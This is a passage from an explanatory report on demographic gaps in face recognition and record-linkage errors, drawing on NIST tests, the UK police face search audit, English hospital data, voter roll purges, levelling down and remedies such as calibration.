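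| South Asia ÷ Eastern Europe | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| Highest ÷ geometric mean | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Algorithm B scores better than Algorithm A in every column that uses Eastern Europe as the reference and worse in all the others. B's largest gap is between East Africans and East Asians, which none of the Eastern European columns measures directly. A buyer who looked only at those columns would choose B, although its false match rate for East Africans is more than twice A's. Yitu's 2019 algorithm had a milder version of B's pattern.

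### What has changed since 2019

Face recognition has become far more accurate overall. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) reports that the leading algorithm in NIST's search tests misses only 0.15% of people in a gallery of more than 10 million. At the threshold used, one search in 1,000 for someone not in the gallery returns a false match.

Some algorithms still have large gaps in false matches. Grother (2024) told an aviation conference that many developers had not solved the problem. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for an algorithm from Innovatrics, using men aged 20 to 35 and one threshold for everyone.

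| Country of birth | Chance of a false match between two men |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| China | 1 in 3,900 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghanaian men is about 15 times the rate for Polish men. The ratio was 18 with Imperial's 2019 algorithm, though for older men. These figures show that seven years of progress in accuracy have not removed the gap everywhere, although one algorithm can't represent the whole industry.

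### From one comparison to a search

A false match rate of 1 in 24,000 may be acceptable at a passport gate, where the system makes one comparison per traveller. A police search compares one photograph with everyone in a gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one stranger:

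FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

FMR is the false match rate per comparison and *N* is the number of people in the gallery. When the result is small, it is close to *N* × FMR. The table applies the formula to Grother's figures for Polish and Ghanaian men, assuming that everyone in the gallery is a man of the same age group and country as the man in the search photograph.

| People in the gallery | FPIR, Polish men | FPIR, Ghanaian men | Ratio | Difference |
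|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 47.6% | 12 | 43.5 points |
| 10,000 | 34.1% | 99.8% | 2.9 | 65.8 points |

As the gallery grows, the difference between the two error rates keeps rising, but their ratio falls because neither rate can exceed 100%. An auditor who reported only the ratio would make the largest gallery look the fairest.

Operators of large galleries need much stricter thresholds than this. To keep the FPIR at 1% with 10 million people in the gallery, the false match rate has to be about one in a billion.

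Real galleries contain several groups. For a person from group *i*, NIST adds up the chances of a false match with each group *j*, which gives approximately

FPIR of group *i* = sum over all groups *j* of (FMR between *i* and *j* × number of people from *j* in the gallery)

A search can have a disparity even when the one-to-one comparisons have none. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million within every group and zero between groups, and the gallery holds 90,000 people from group B and 10,000 white people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 8.6% for group B and 1.0% for white people. A stricter threshold would lower both rates but would not make them equal.

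The makeup of the gallery can greatly affect subgroup error rates in NIST's search test. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a gallery of about 350,000 people, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. In its examples, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, and the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times that rate.

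The ratio for East Asian women is ten times the ratio for West African women, but the gallery held nearly nine times as many East Asian women. If false matches occurred only within groups, dividing by the number of women from each group in the gallery would give per-comparison ratios of about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. NIST warns that its false positive identification rates (FPIR) don't carry over to other galleries for this reason. With another algorithm in the same test, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

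The formula applies only to algorithms that search by making *N* separate comparisons. Most do, but a significant minority adjust their scores to keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces differences between groups. In 2019 Grother and colleagues detected no gaps in false positives for some search algorithms, including those from Idemia and NEC. An auditor has to test such algorithms by running searches, because one-to-one comparisons don't predict how they will behave.

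### The search tool for the UK police database

British police forces search custody photographs in the Police National Database with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The UK government commissioned a test of the algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory published in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, most of them real custody photographs. The gallery had about 30,000 images for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

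When the system only ranked the gallery by similarity, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. The false positive columns below give the share of searches for someone not in the gallery that returned someone else. The missed columns give the share of searches for someone in the gallery that did not return them.

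| Threshold | False positive: white | Asian | Black | Missed: white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.2% |

White people have the lowest false positive rate at every threshold where there are any false positives, so using the group with the lowest rate as the reference would give the same results as using white people. For missed matches, the results would differ. At a threshold of 0.90, Black people's missed match rate is 4.4 points higher than white people's but 11.0 points higher than Asian people's, and white people's rate is 6.6 points higher than Asian people's. At 0.80, white people have the highest missed match rate of the three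 groups, though by less than a point.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate, which suggests that all the false positives for white people came from a single volunteer. The ratio of about 10 at a threshold of 0.75 is more reliable. The existence of a gap is not in doubt, since the laboratory found a statistically significant difference between white people and the other two groups at the higher threshold.

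The laboratory tested missed matches for significance at a threshold of 0.90 and false positives at 0.80, choosing thresholds where each kind of error varied enough to measure. No single threshold produces both headline results, because there were no false positives at 0.90 and the groups' missed match rates were within a percentage point of each other at 0.80.

Splitting the groups by sex changes the results more than changing the reference group does. These are the false positive rates:

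| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the 5.5% false positive rate for Black people came almost entirely from women. At 0.90, the system missed 17.0% of Black men and 9.9% of Black women, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. An audit by ethnicity alone would show that Black people had high rates of both errors, but not that false positives mainly affected women and missed matches were more common among men.

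These rates can't be applied directly to police searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the real database has more than 19 million custody photographs, making it over 100 times larger than the test gallery. If the algorithm makes a separate comparison with each photograph, the overall false positive rate at 0.85 could rise from 0.2% to nearly 20%. The real database is also unlikely to contain equal numbers from each group.

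The mix of people in the search photographs also affects who comes up as a false candidate. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results if that mix matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. Asian men, who account for about 7% of arrests among the six groups, would make up 27% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men, who account for 69% of arrests, would make up 29%. Both estimates assume the test's balanced gallery.

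### The response to the UK test

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before the test was published. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted in DIGIT, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

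Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use the biased version. If the more accurate version just had a higher threshold, we would expect it to produce fewer suspects. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive but increased the share of people the system missed from 1% to 8%.

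On 15 December 2025, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government had already acted on the findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The Home Office (2025) also commissioned a test of a second algorithm, from Idemia, for a planned national face-matching service. In NIST's 2019 study, Idemia's search algorithms had no detectable gaps in false positives, but that is weak evidence of how a newer version would perform on British police photographs.

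## What the two errors do to people and to statistics

Whether an error harms the person concerned depends on what the match is used for, both in linking records and in recognizing faces. In a police face search, a false match can make an unrelated person a suspect, while a missed match may benefit the person the police are looking for.

| Purpose of the link | False match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
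| Bring up a patient's history | The doctor sees another patient's allergies and medicines | The doctor doesn't see the patient's own |
| Find people who owe money | A stranger gets the bill | The debtor doesn't |
| Find voters who have moved | A voter who hasn't moved may lose their registration | An out-of-date registration stays on the roll |
| Check new voters against other official records | An incorrect registration may pass | A valid registration may go on hold |

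In a hospital, both errors put patients at risk, as in the two HSIB cases. Barboi and colleagues note that false matches can also expose private information. In debt collection, a missed match costs the creditor money and benefits the debtor. Suppose a system misses 9% of true matches for group B and 4% for white people. The white-centric disparity is +5 points in both settings, but group B is worse off at the hospital and better off with the debt collector.

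Election offices can harm voters with either error. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes Georgia's "exact match" law, which required a new registration to match driver or Social Security records exactly. A typing error or a different spelling of a name could cause a missed match and put the registration on hold. When an election office looks for people who have moved away, a false match harms the voter. Advocacy groups also disagree about which error is worse. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) reports that some equate removing registrations with disenfranchisement, while others complain that the lists are full of errors.

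### English hospital records

English hospitals send their records to a national data set called Hospital Episode Statistics. Before researchers receive the data, an algorithm gives the same code to all the records that seem to belong to one patient. In the version that researchers tested in 2015, two records had to agree on sex and date of birth, and also on one of the following:

- the NHS number
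- the hospital's own patient number and the postcode
- the postcode alone, provided that the NHS numbers didn't conflict

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) applied these rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales. A clinical registry had already linked these admissions, using names as well and checking doubtful pairs by hand. Compared with the registry's links, the rules falsely matched 176 of the 77,810 admissions with no true match (0.2%) and missed the match for 3,609 of the 88,596 that had one (4.1%).

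Both errors were more common among most minority groups. The table gives each group's odds of having at least one error, relative to white patients and adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and other factors.

| | False match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.16 | 1.35 |
| Black | 4.12 | 3.59 |
| Other | 3.23 | 2.38 |
| Mixed (neither figure significant) | 1.56 | 1.17 |

The figures for false matches are imprecise because only 11 Black patients and 10 Asian patients had one. The 95% interval for Black patients runs from 1.81 to 9.38. Still, these groups had more of both errors, rather than more of one and fewer of the other.

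The rules didn't use names, so the gaps can't come from how the algorithm compares spellings. Missing identifiers are a more likely cause. In hospital records from 2010 to 2015, the NHS number was missing from 0.8% of white patients' records, 1.5% of Asian patients' and 1.9% of Black patients'.

Those figures come from a follow-up by Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017), *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*. It tested a remedy on about 417,000 hospital records of children and young adults. The remedy adds a final step that scores the pairs the rules reject, so a pair can match even if one identifier is missing or different. The table gives the missed match rates.

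| | 1998–2003, rules only | 1998–2003, with scoring | 2010–2015, rules only | 2010–2015, with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mixed | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Asian | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Black | 7.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chinese and other | 11.7% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Not recorded | 10.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In the older records, scoring cut the gap between the "Chinese and other" group and white patients from 4.9 points to 0.7. White patients' rate fell too, so the narrower gap didn't come from worse results for them. But scoring also slightly increased false matches, from 1.5% to 1.9% of the older records with no true match. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues don't report false matches by ethnic group, so it is unclear which groups the increase affected.

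The mixed group had the lowest missed match rate in the older records. With that group as the reference, white patients would be 3.1 points worse off under the original rules. But hospitals had no "mixed" category until April 2001, and data quality was improving throughout the period. The group had only 142 records, and 17% of them lacked an NHS number, compared with 38% of white patients' records. Its low rate probably reflects when its records were made. More than half of the older records had no ethnicity recorded, so every rate in those two columns is less certain.

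By 2010–2015 the ethnic gaps were under a percentage point, but the rules still missed 31.6% of matches for patients with addresses outside England. This was the largest gap, and an audit by ethnicity alone would not have found it. Scoring reduced the missed-match rate for these patients to 0.8%.

### Gaps that disappear or reverse elsewhere

Australian health data show how much these gaps depend on local record-keeping. In four large sets of hospital and emergency department records, the same linkage method did worse for people born since 1980 than for those born before 1950 in all four sets, and worse for people in remote areas in three. The largest gap was in Western Australia's hospitals, where the method missed 10.4% of true matches for remote patients and 3.7% for patients in major cities. About 28% of people in remote areas are Indigenous, compared with 1% in the cities, but the files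 didn't record Indigenous status, so nobody could directly measure the gap between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients.

In Western Australia's hospital records, errors were generally more common for people in poorer areas, but in New South Wales they were more common for people in richer areas, probably because private hospitals there did not supply names.

In the Indiana study, too, matching accuracy often depended more on the source of the records than on the patient's group. Matching was less accurate in newborn screening records than in the state's general health records for Asian, Black and white patients alike. Within the newborn records, accuracy was similar across races. However, Barboi and colleagues ran the algorithm separately for each group, which probably produced different weights for each. A hospital that runs one version for everybody might see larger gaps.

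### Wisconsin's suspected movers

False matches in health records are often hard to detect because nobody tells the patient, but a voter who loses their registration may find out at the polling station. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) used a quirk of Wisconsin's procedures to count some of these voters.

In 2017 a non-profit called ERIC, which compares states' voter registrations with driver, postal and other records, flagged 341,855 Wisconsin registrations because the voters seemed to have moved. The state sent each voter a postcard. Only 6,153 people replied to confirm their address, and the state took everyone else off the roll. After some of those removed turned up to vote in February 2018, the state restored 12,133 registrations and printed separate poll books listing most of the remaining suspected movers. Anyone in these books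 who still lived at the listed address could sign and vote.

Because ERIC's lists are confidential, Huber and colleagues used poll books, which are public. They collected books listing 60,145 people from a random sample of precincts and checked the state's voter files to see who had voted from the supposedly outdated address. They estimate that about 4% of the suspected movers statewide did so.

The next table follows from their regression results. They estimated each person's race as a set of probabilities, so the figures in the table depend on those estimates.

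| | Voted at the flagged address, share of all suspected movers | Share of suspected movers who voted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Black | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Hispanic | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 11.2% |

If all minority groups were combined, the first column would be about 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for white people in that version of the model. The rates for Asian and white people did not differ significantly, so using Asian people as the reference group would barely change the gaps for Black and Hispanic people.

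The rates in the first column are too low for every group because they leave out people who hadn't moved but didn't vote. They could also overstate the error rate of a group that votes more, relative to other groups. The second column avoids the turnout problem by counting only people who voted, but its rates are probably too high because a vote from an old address is easier to trace than a vote from a new one. The Black and Hispanic rates are well above the white rate in both columns, so differences in turnout don't explain the gap.

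Some of these errors were false matches, in which ERIC confused a voter with someone else. In other cases, ERIC linked voters to their own records but drew the wrong conclusion, for example because someone had registered a car at a holiday home or two offices had spelt a street name differently. The table therefore measures errors in the whole process, and the linkage may account for only part of the gap.

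Huber and colleagues found that adjusting for flats and crowded households hardly changed the gap, although they had expected these to explain much of it because such addresses are harder to compare. They suspect that the reason is frequent moves, which make it harder to tell which of several addresses is the latest. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third, so where people live explains some of it.

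The poll books and Wisconsin's election-day registration limited the harm. In a state with an earlier registration deadline, a voter who learned of the mistake at the polling station might be unable to vote. Wrongful removals have continued elsewhere. In 2024, Ohio officials announced the removal of 158,857 registrations. Sweeney and Visnaw found in *Measuring Mistakes* that at least 1% of these voters, or about 1,600 people, lost their registrations in error and had to take action to stay registered.

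### When linkage hides a group's disadvantage

Linkage errors can also harm people who never learn of them, by distorting the statistics that governments use to find inequality. In an invented example, researchers compare death rates by linking a list of people to the death register and counting anyone without a link as alive. The linkage misses 5% of deaths among white people and 25% in group B.

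| | White | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 100 | 120 |
| True death rate | 10% | 12% |
| Deaths the linkage misses | 5 | 30 |
| Observed death rate | 9.5% | 9.0% |

Group B's death rate is really 2 points higher, but it appears to be half a point lower. The calculation is:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − missed match rate)

If the linkage missed 20.8% of deaths in group B, the two observed rates would be equal, and the data would not show group B's disadvantage whichever group was used as the reference.

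Equal missed match rates would preserve the ratio between the two groups' death rates but shrink the difference. If the linkage missed 25% of deaths in both groups, the observed rates would be 7.5% and 9.0%. Group B's rate would still be 1.2 times the white rate, but the gap would fall from 2 percentage points to 1.5.

Reversals like this have happened in real research. Poor linkage once made men with HIV appear to be hospitalized at 0.46 times the rate of the general population, but the figure was 1.45 with better linkage.

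Missed matches distort hospital readmission rates by removing a readmission and adding a patient. Doidge and Harron (2019) explain in *Reflections on modern methods* that two linked admissions count as one person admitted twice, but if the link is missing they count as two people admitted once each. In the 2017 English study, the odds of readmission for patients with no fixed address were 0.58 times those for patients from areas that weren't deprived. The original rules put this ratio at 0.40, which made homeless patients look much less likely to return than they were. With the scoring step, the estimate was 0.60. The bias in the comparison between Black and white patients was far smaller, with the original rules giving 0.81 instead of 0.78.

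False matches usually make groups look more alike. If a person's ethnicity comes from one file and their health data from another, a false match gives them a stranger's health data. When the strangers come from the whole population, each group's measured rate moves towards the average and the gap between groups narrows. Harron and colleagues describe this effect as typical, but not the only one possible. The gap should narrow less if most false matches join people in the same group, as may happen when names are similar, because the stranger's data then still reflect that group's health.

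Links to a death register are an exception, because a false match there can count a living person as dead but can't remove a real death from the count. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) notes that such false matches can make a rate too high. If they are more common in one group, they can make that group look disadvantaged when it isn't, or exaggerate a real disadvantage.

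### How often the distortion is serious

*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) found 13 publications that examined how linkage errors affect results, and in 11 of them the effect was considerable. False matches made estimated effects smaller, while missed matches made estimates less precise and left out some groups more than others.

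Thirteen publications is a small number, and researchers are probably more likely to investigate linkage errors, and to publish what they find, when they expect a problem. We therefore can't conclude that linkage errors seriously distort 85% of linked research.

In other cases, unequal linkage did little damage. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* describes a linkage of English mental health records to the 2011 census. Only half the records linked, and match rates were lowest for young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. Yet when the researchers weighted the linked records to make up for the missing ones, their mortality estimates hardly changed. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* reports that in Switzerland the share of deaths that failed to link varied somewhat with education and nationality, but adding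 those deaths back made little difference to the results by education.

One reason for such results is that an unlinked person may drop out of a study instead of being counted as alive. Suppose the 25% loss in group B affects living and dead people equally, and the researchers exclude everyone they can't link. They are left with 750 people and 90 deaths, which gives the correct rate of 12%. The rate is biased only if the people who drop out die at a different rate from the rest. Weighting can correct for known differences, such as age, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

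So an auditor needs to know what happens to unlinked records to judge whether a gap in linkage will distort a statistic. Britain's statistics on COVID-19 deaths by ethnicity involved both kinds of loss. Statisticians usually found a dead person's ethnicity by linking the death record to the census by NHS number. But offices were slow to add NHS numbers to new death records. Gammon, Shipsey and colleagues (2022) report in *Bespoke automated linkage to enable analysis of covid deaths by ethnicity* that this method linked only about 30% of the deaths from March and early April 2020. In three days, their team at the Office for National Statistics designed and ran a replacement that used other personal details.

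Later research needed NHS numbers to link people in the 2011 census to their health records. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* reports that 94.6% of people were linked, but that the odds of failure were 4.1 times as high for Chinese people as for White British people and 5.8 times as high for the "other" ethnic group. Whether these large disparities biased the death rates depends on whether unlinked people died at different rates from linked people.

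### Errors per check and errors per person

Even a perfectly measured error rate doesn't give the risk to each member of a group, because systems may check some groups more often than others. Suppose a city checks residents' records against a list of debtors, and the false match rate is the share of checks that end in a false match. If two groups have the same rate but the city checks members of one group more often, they face a higher average risk of being falsely matched.

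| | White | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per 1,000 members in a year | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| False match rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| False matches per 1,000 members in a year | 1 | 4 | 1 |

An audit of error rates would find no disparity for group B and a rate twice as high for group C. But members of group B are four times as likely as white people to get a stranger's bill, while members of group C are just as likely as white people to get one. Changing the reference group in the second row would not reveal group B's problem, because its false match rate is the same as the white rate.

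Equal false match rates show that a check is equally likely to go wrong for each group. That is useful for judging the software, and a supplier can't be held responsible for how often the city runs it. The rates don't show whether the city has good reason to check group B so often, or how many of its members are harmed by the mistakes. The same questions arise if police run face searches for people from some groups more often.

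The Wisconsin rates have this limitation too. They are shares of flagged registrants, and Huber and colleagues don't report what share of each racial group ERIC flagged. If ERIC flagged minority voters more often than white voters, the gap per registered voter would be wider than the gap in the table.

Flagging rates alone aren't enough to compare errors between groups either. Huber and colleagues cite research showing that 90 of North Carolina's 100 counties removed minority voters from the rolls at higher rates than white voters between 2016 and 2018. Minority voters move more often, so some of that difference would be expected even if every removal was correct.

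A dispute over Georgia's voter roll shows how much racial differences in flagging rates depend on which flagged voters are included. In July 2025 the state sent cancellation notices to nearly 478,000 voters. Capital B (2025) reported that the advocacy group Fair Fight found Black people made up 32% of the list, close to their 31% share of registered voters. When Fair Fight left out people who had since voted in other states, and so were the most likely to have moved away, the Black share rose to more than 44%. The white share of this shorter list was about 35%, although white people are roughly half of Georgia's voters. A Black voter was therefore about twice as likely as a white voter to be on the shorter list. Neither count shows how many of the listed people still lived at their registered address.

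Missed matches accumulate in a similar way for people with many records. If a hospital system misses 2% of true matches in every group, a patient whose history depends on one link has a 2% chance of a gap. A patient whose history depends on ten links has about an 18% chance of at least one gap (1 − 0.98¹⁰), if the errors are independent. A group with more long-term illness will therefore have more patients with incomplete histories, even though the system is equally accurate for every group.

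## Acting on an audit and reporting it

An organisation that wants to close a gap can do so by serving white people worse. Any target that depends only on the difference between groups, such as "no gap with white people", allows this. In North Carolina, the new method almost closed the gap in missed matches between Black and white voters, but it missed more matches for both groups.

### The argument against levelling down

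Suppose a hospital's record-matching system misses 4% of true matches for white patients and 8% for group B. The hospital could close the gap by randomly breaking one in 24 of white patients' correct links. More white patients would then see a doctor who lacks their history, and nobody in group B would be better off.

Philosophers call this levelling down. According to the levelling-down objection, popularized by Derek Parfit, anyone who values equality for its own sake must count the hospital's change as an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making software fair level down by default, because their designers define fairness as a smaller gap between groups. When this happens, readers of an audit that reports only the gap can't see who was harmed to close it.

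The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. Group B's patients have a comparative complaint because the hospital loses their records more often than other people's. Every patient whose record goes missing has a non-comparative complaint, whatever happens to anyone else. Levelling down, which here means losing more of the other patients' records until the rates match, removes the comparative complaint by giving more patients a non-comparative one.

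People who value equality can accept Parfit's conclusion without supporting the hospital's change, which may be better in one respect but much worse overall. Equality can also matter because it affects how people relate to each other. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the proper scope of equality depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. If group B's patients learn that the hospital keeps losing their records but not other people's, the gap may be humiliating as well as dangerous. Closing the gap by losing more records might remove the humiliation, but that seems a poor reason to do it.

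The better defence concerns scarce resources. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making a favoured group worse off may be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in access to something scarce. Staff time is scarce, though correct links mostly are not, since finding one patient's history doesn't stop the software from finding another's. If the hospital moves its reviewers from white patients' doubtful pairs to group B's, white patients lose something and group B gains. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses like this, which someone must bear because resources are limited, from the extra losses that a method of enforcing fairness can cause.

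Levelling down doesn't require a white reference group, as a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department shows. Meta agreed to change how it shows housing advertisements. The reference is the mix of people eligible to see each advertisement, weighted by how many advertisements they usually see. If women received 60% of the views and the reference was 50%, the "variance" would be 10%. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance by estimated race below 10% for 81% of them.

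In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The researchers also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did and cost advertisers less. The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance receives no data on costs, so the reviewer can confirm that the variance fell but not whether people lost access.

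### Reporting each group's own change

An auditor can guard against this by reporting the change in each group's own error rate alongside every change in the gap. In the invented example below, each of four changes to the hospital's system reduces the gap from 4 points to 1.

| | White missed match rate | Group B missed match rate | White change | Group B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 8% | | |
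| Clerks record names better | 3% | 4% | −1 point | −4 points |
| Reviewers move to group B's records | 5% | 6% | +1 point | −2 points |
| System breaks some white patients' links | 7% | 8% | +3 points | 0 |
| Supplier installs worse software | 9% | 10% | +5 points | +2 points |

A report of white-centric disparities would show zero for white patients in all five rows and the same improvement for group B in the last four. The rule also has to cover false matches, because a looser threshold could produce the figures in the second row while causing many more false matches.

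The rule shows who would be worse off after a transfer like the reviewers' move, but not whether the transfer is worth making. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard, a minimum standard that the system has to meet for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, so levelling down can't take any group below its baseline.

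The hospital can move its reviewers if the baseline is a 6% limit for everyone, but not if it is each group's present error rate, because the move would raise the rate for white patients. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" doesn't by itself specify what has to stay above the minimum. For a matching system, the minimum should cover both kinds of error.

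### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on why the errors occur, which the gap alone doesn't reveal.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost in the other error | Needs the person's group when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recording of names and identifiers | Missing or garbled data | Usually none | No |
| Separate match weights | Groups' records go wrong in different ways | More false matches where the weights are more forgiving | Yes, if the weights vary by ethnicity |
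| Score calibration | One group's scores run higher or lower | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other | Yes |
| Separate thresholds | The same | The same | Yes |
| Human review | Pairs that software can't settle | Depends on the reviewers | No, but names may reveal it |

Better recording is the only one of these that adds information, so it can reduce both errors at once. The English hospital records described earlier suggest how much it can help. The gap in missed matches between the "Chinese and other" group and white patients fell from 4.9 points in 1998–2003 to 0.6 in 2010–2015 as the quality of the records improved, while the linkage rules stayed the same. Hospitals can also keep old details instead of overwriting them. In the national patient register, 55% of children have at least two postcodes in their first year of life, so if a system stores only the latest one, correct records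 for the same child will often disagree. Better recording takes staff time, creates more personal data to protect, and doesn't help with records that already exist.

### Weights that reflect how records go wrong

The Fellegi–Sunter method normally uses one set of weights for everybody. If two records of the same person agree on postcode 95% of the time, a disagreement subtracts about 4.3 points from the match score. For a group whose members move more often and agree only 70% of the time, it should subtract about 1.7. The general weights therefore subtract 2.6 points too many for each disagreement in this group, so more of its matches are missed. Separate weights correct this, but they also add 2.6 points to the score of two strangers in the group who share a name and birth date but live in different places, which makes a false match more likely.

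Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, tested such weights on 30,000 English hospital records of infants, children and young adults. They calculated a separate set for each of 36 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, and for each of 388 hospitals. Sex and date of birth were wrong or missing in only 0.11% of records, but postcodes were wrong or missing in 53%, largely because 83% of infants' records had none.

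In a simulation that held false matches at 1%, the standard weights found 79% of true matches and the weights by age, sex and ethnicity found 97%. The true readmission rate was 8.8%. The estimate was 7.4% with the standard weights, 8.7% with the weights by age, sex and ethnicity, and 8.8% with weights based on each hospital's usual mistakes. At least for this overall rate, the hospital's usual mistakes were as useful as the patient's ethnicity, and using them raises fewer legal problems.

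The improvement may be smaller in practice. The researchers drew their simulated records from the same data they had used to calculate the weights, with an average of about 77 true matches per hospital, which favours weights fitted to small groups. The standard weights also did as badly when 0.5% of NHS numbers were wrong as when 30% were, which is odd because almost any weights should find nearly all the matches when NHS numbers are nearly perfect. Holding false matches at 1% overall also doesn't hold them at 1% in each group.

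### Aligning the scores

Calibration leaves the matching software alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Moslemi and Milani propose two versions. The simpler one works as follows:

1. Score a sample of pairs and sort each group's scores from highest to lowest. Nobody needs to know which pairs truly match.
2. Find the new pair's rank within its own group.
3. Look up the score at the same relative rank in the other group.
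4. Average the two scores, weighting each group by its share of the sample.

In their example, the sample has nine majority pairs and six minority pairs. A new majority pair scores 0.34, which puts it two-thirds of the way down the majority list. The scores at that rank are 0.31 for the majority and 0.46 for the minority. Weighting these by each group's share of the sample gives the pair a new score of 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.37.

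Afterwards, the same share of each group's pairs passes any threshold. That is the wrong goal if true matches are more common in one group. Suppose 10% of the pairs in one group are true matches and 20% in another, and the system declares 15% of each to be matches. Then at least a third of the first group's declared matches are false, and the system misses at least a quarter of the second group's true matches.

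The second version avoids much of this problem. Matching scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so it splits the pairs into those two clusters and calibrates each one separately. The table shows one of the tests, which used product records with Microsoft products as the minority. It reports the same measure as before, the gap between the groups added up over all thresholds.

| | Before | Simple calibration | Calibration within clusters |
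|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed matches | 15.0% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Gaps in both errors, added | 19.5% | 30.9% | 7.4% |

The simple version found more of the minority's true matches and fewer of the majority's, and apparently overshot.

Calibration also needs a suitable sample. On song records, the simple version cut the gap in declared matches from 13.8% to 0.7% when it used the pairs to be scored as the sample. Using the software's training data instead left the gap unchanged, and with a different matcher the gap grew from 10.8% to 13.9%.

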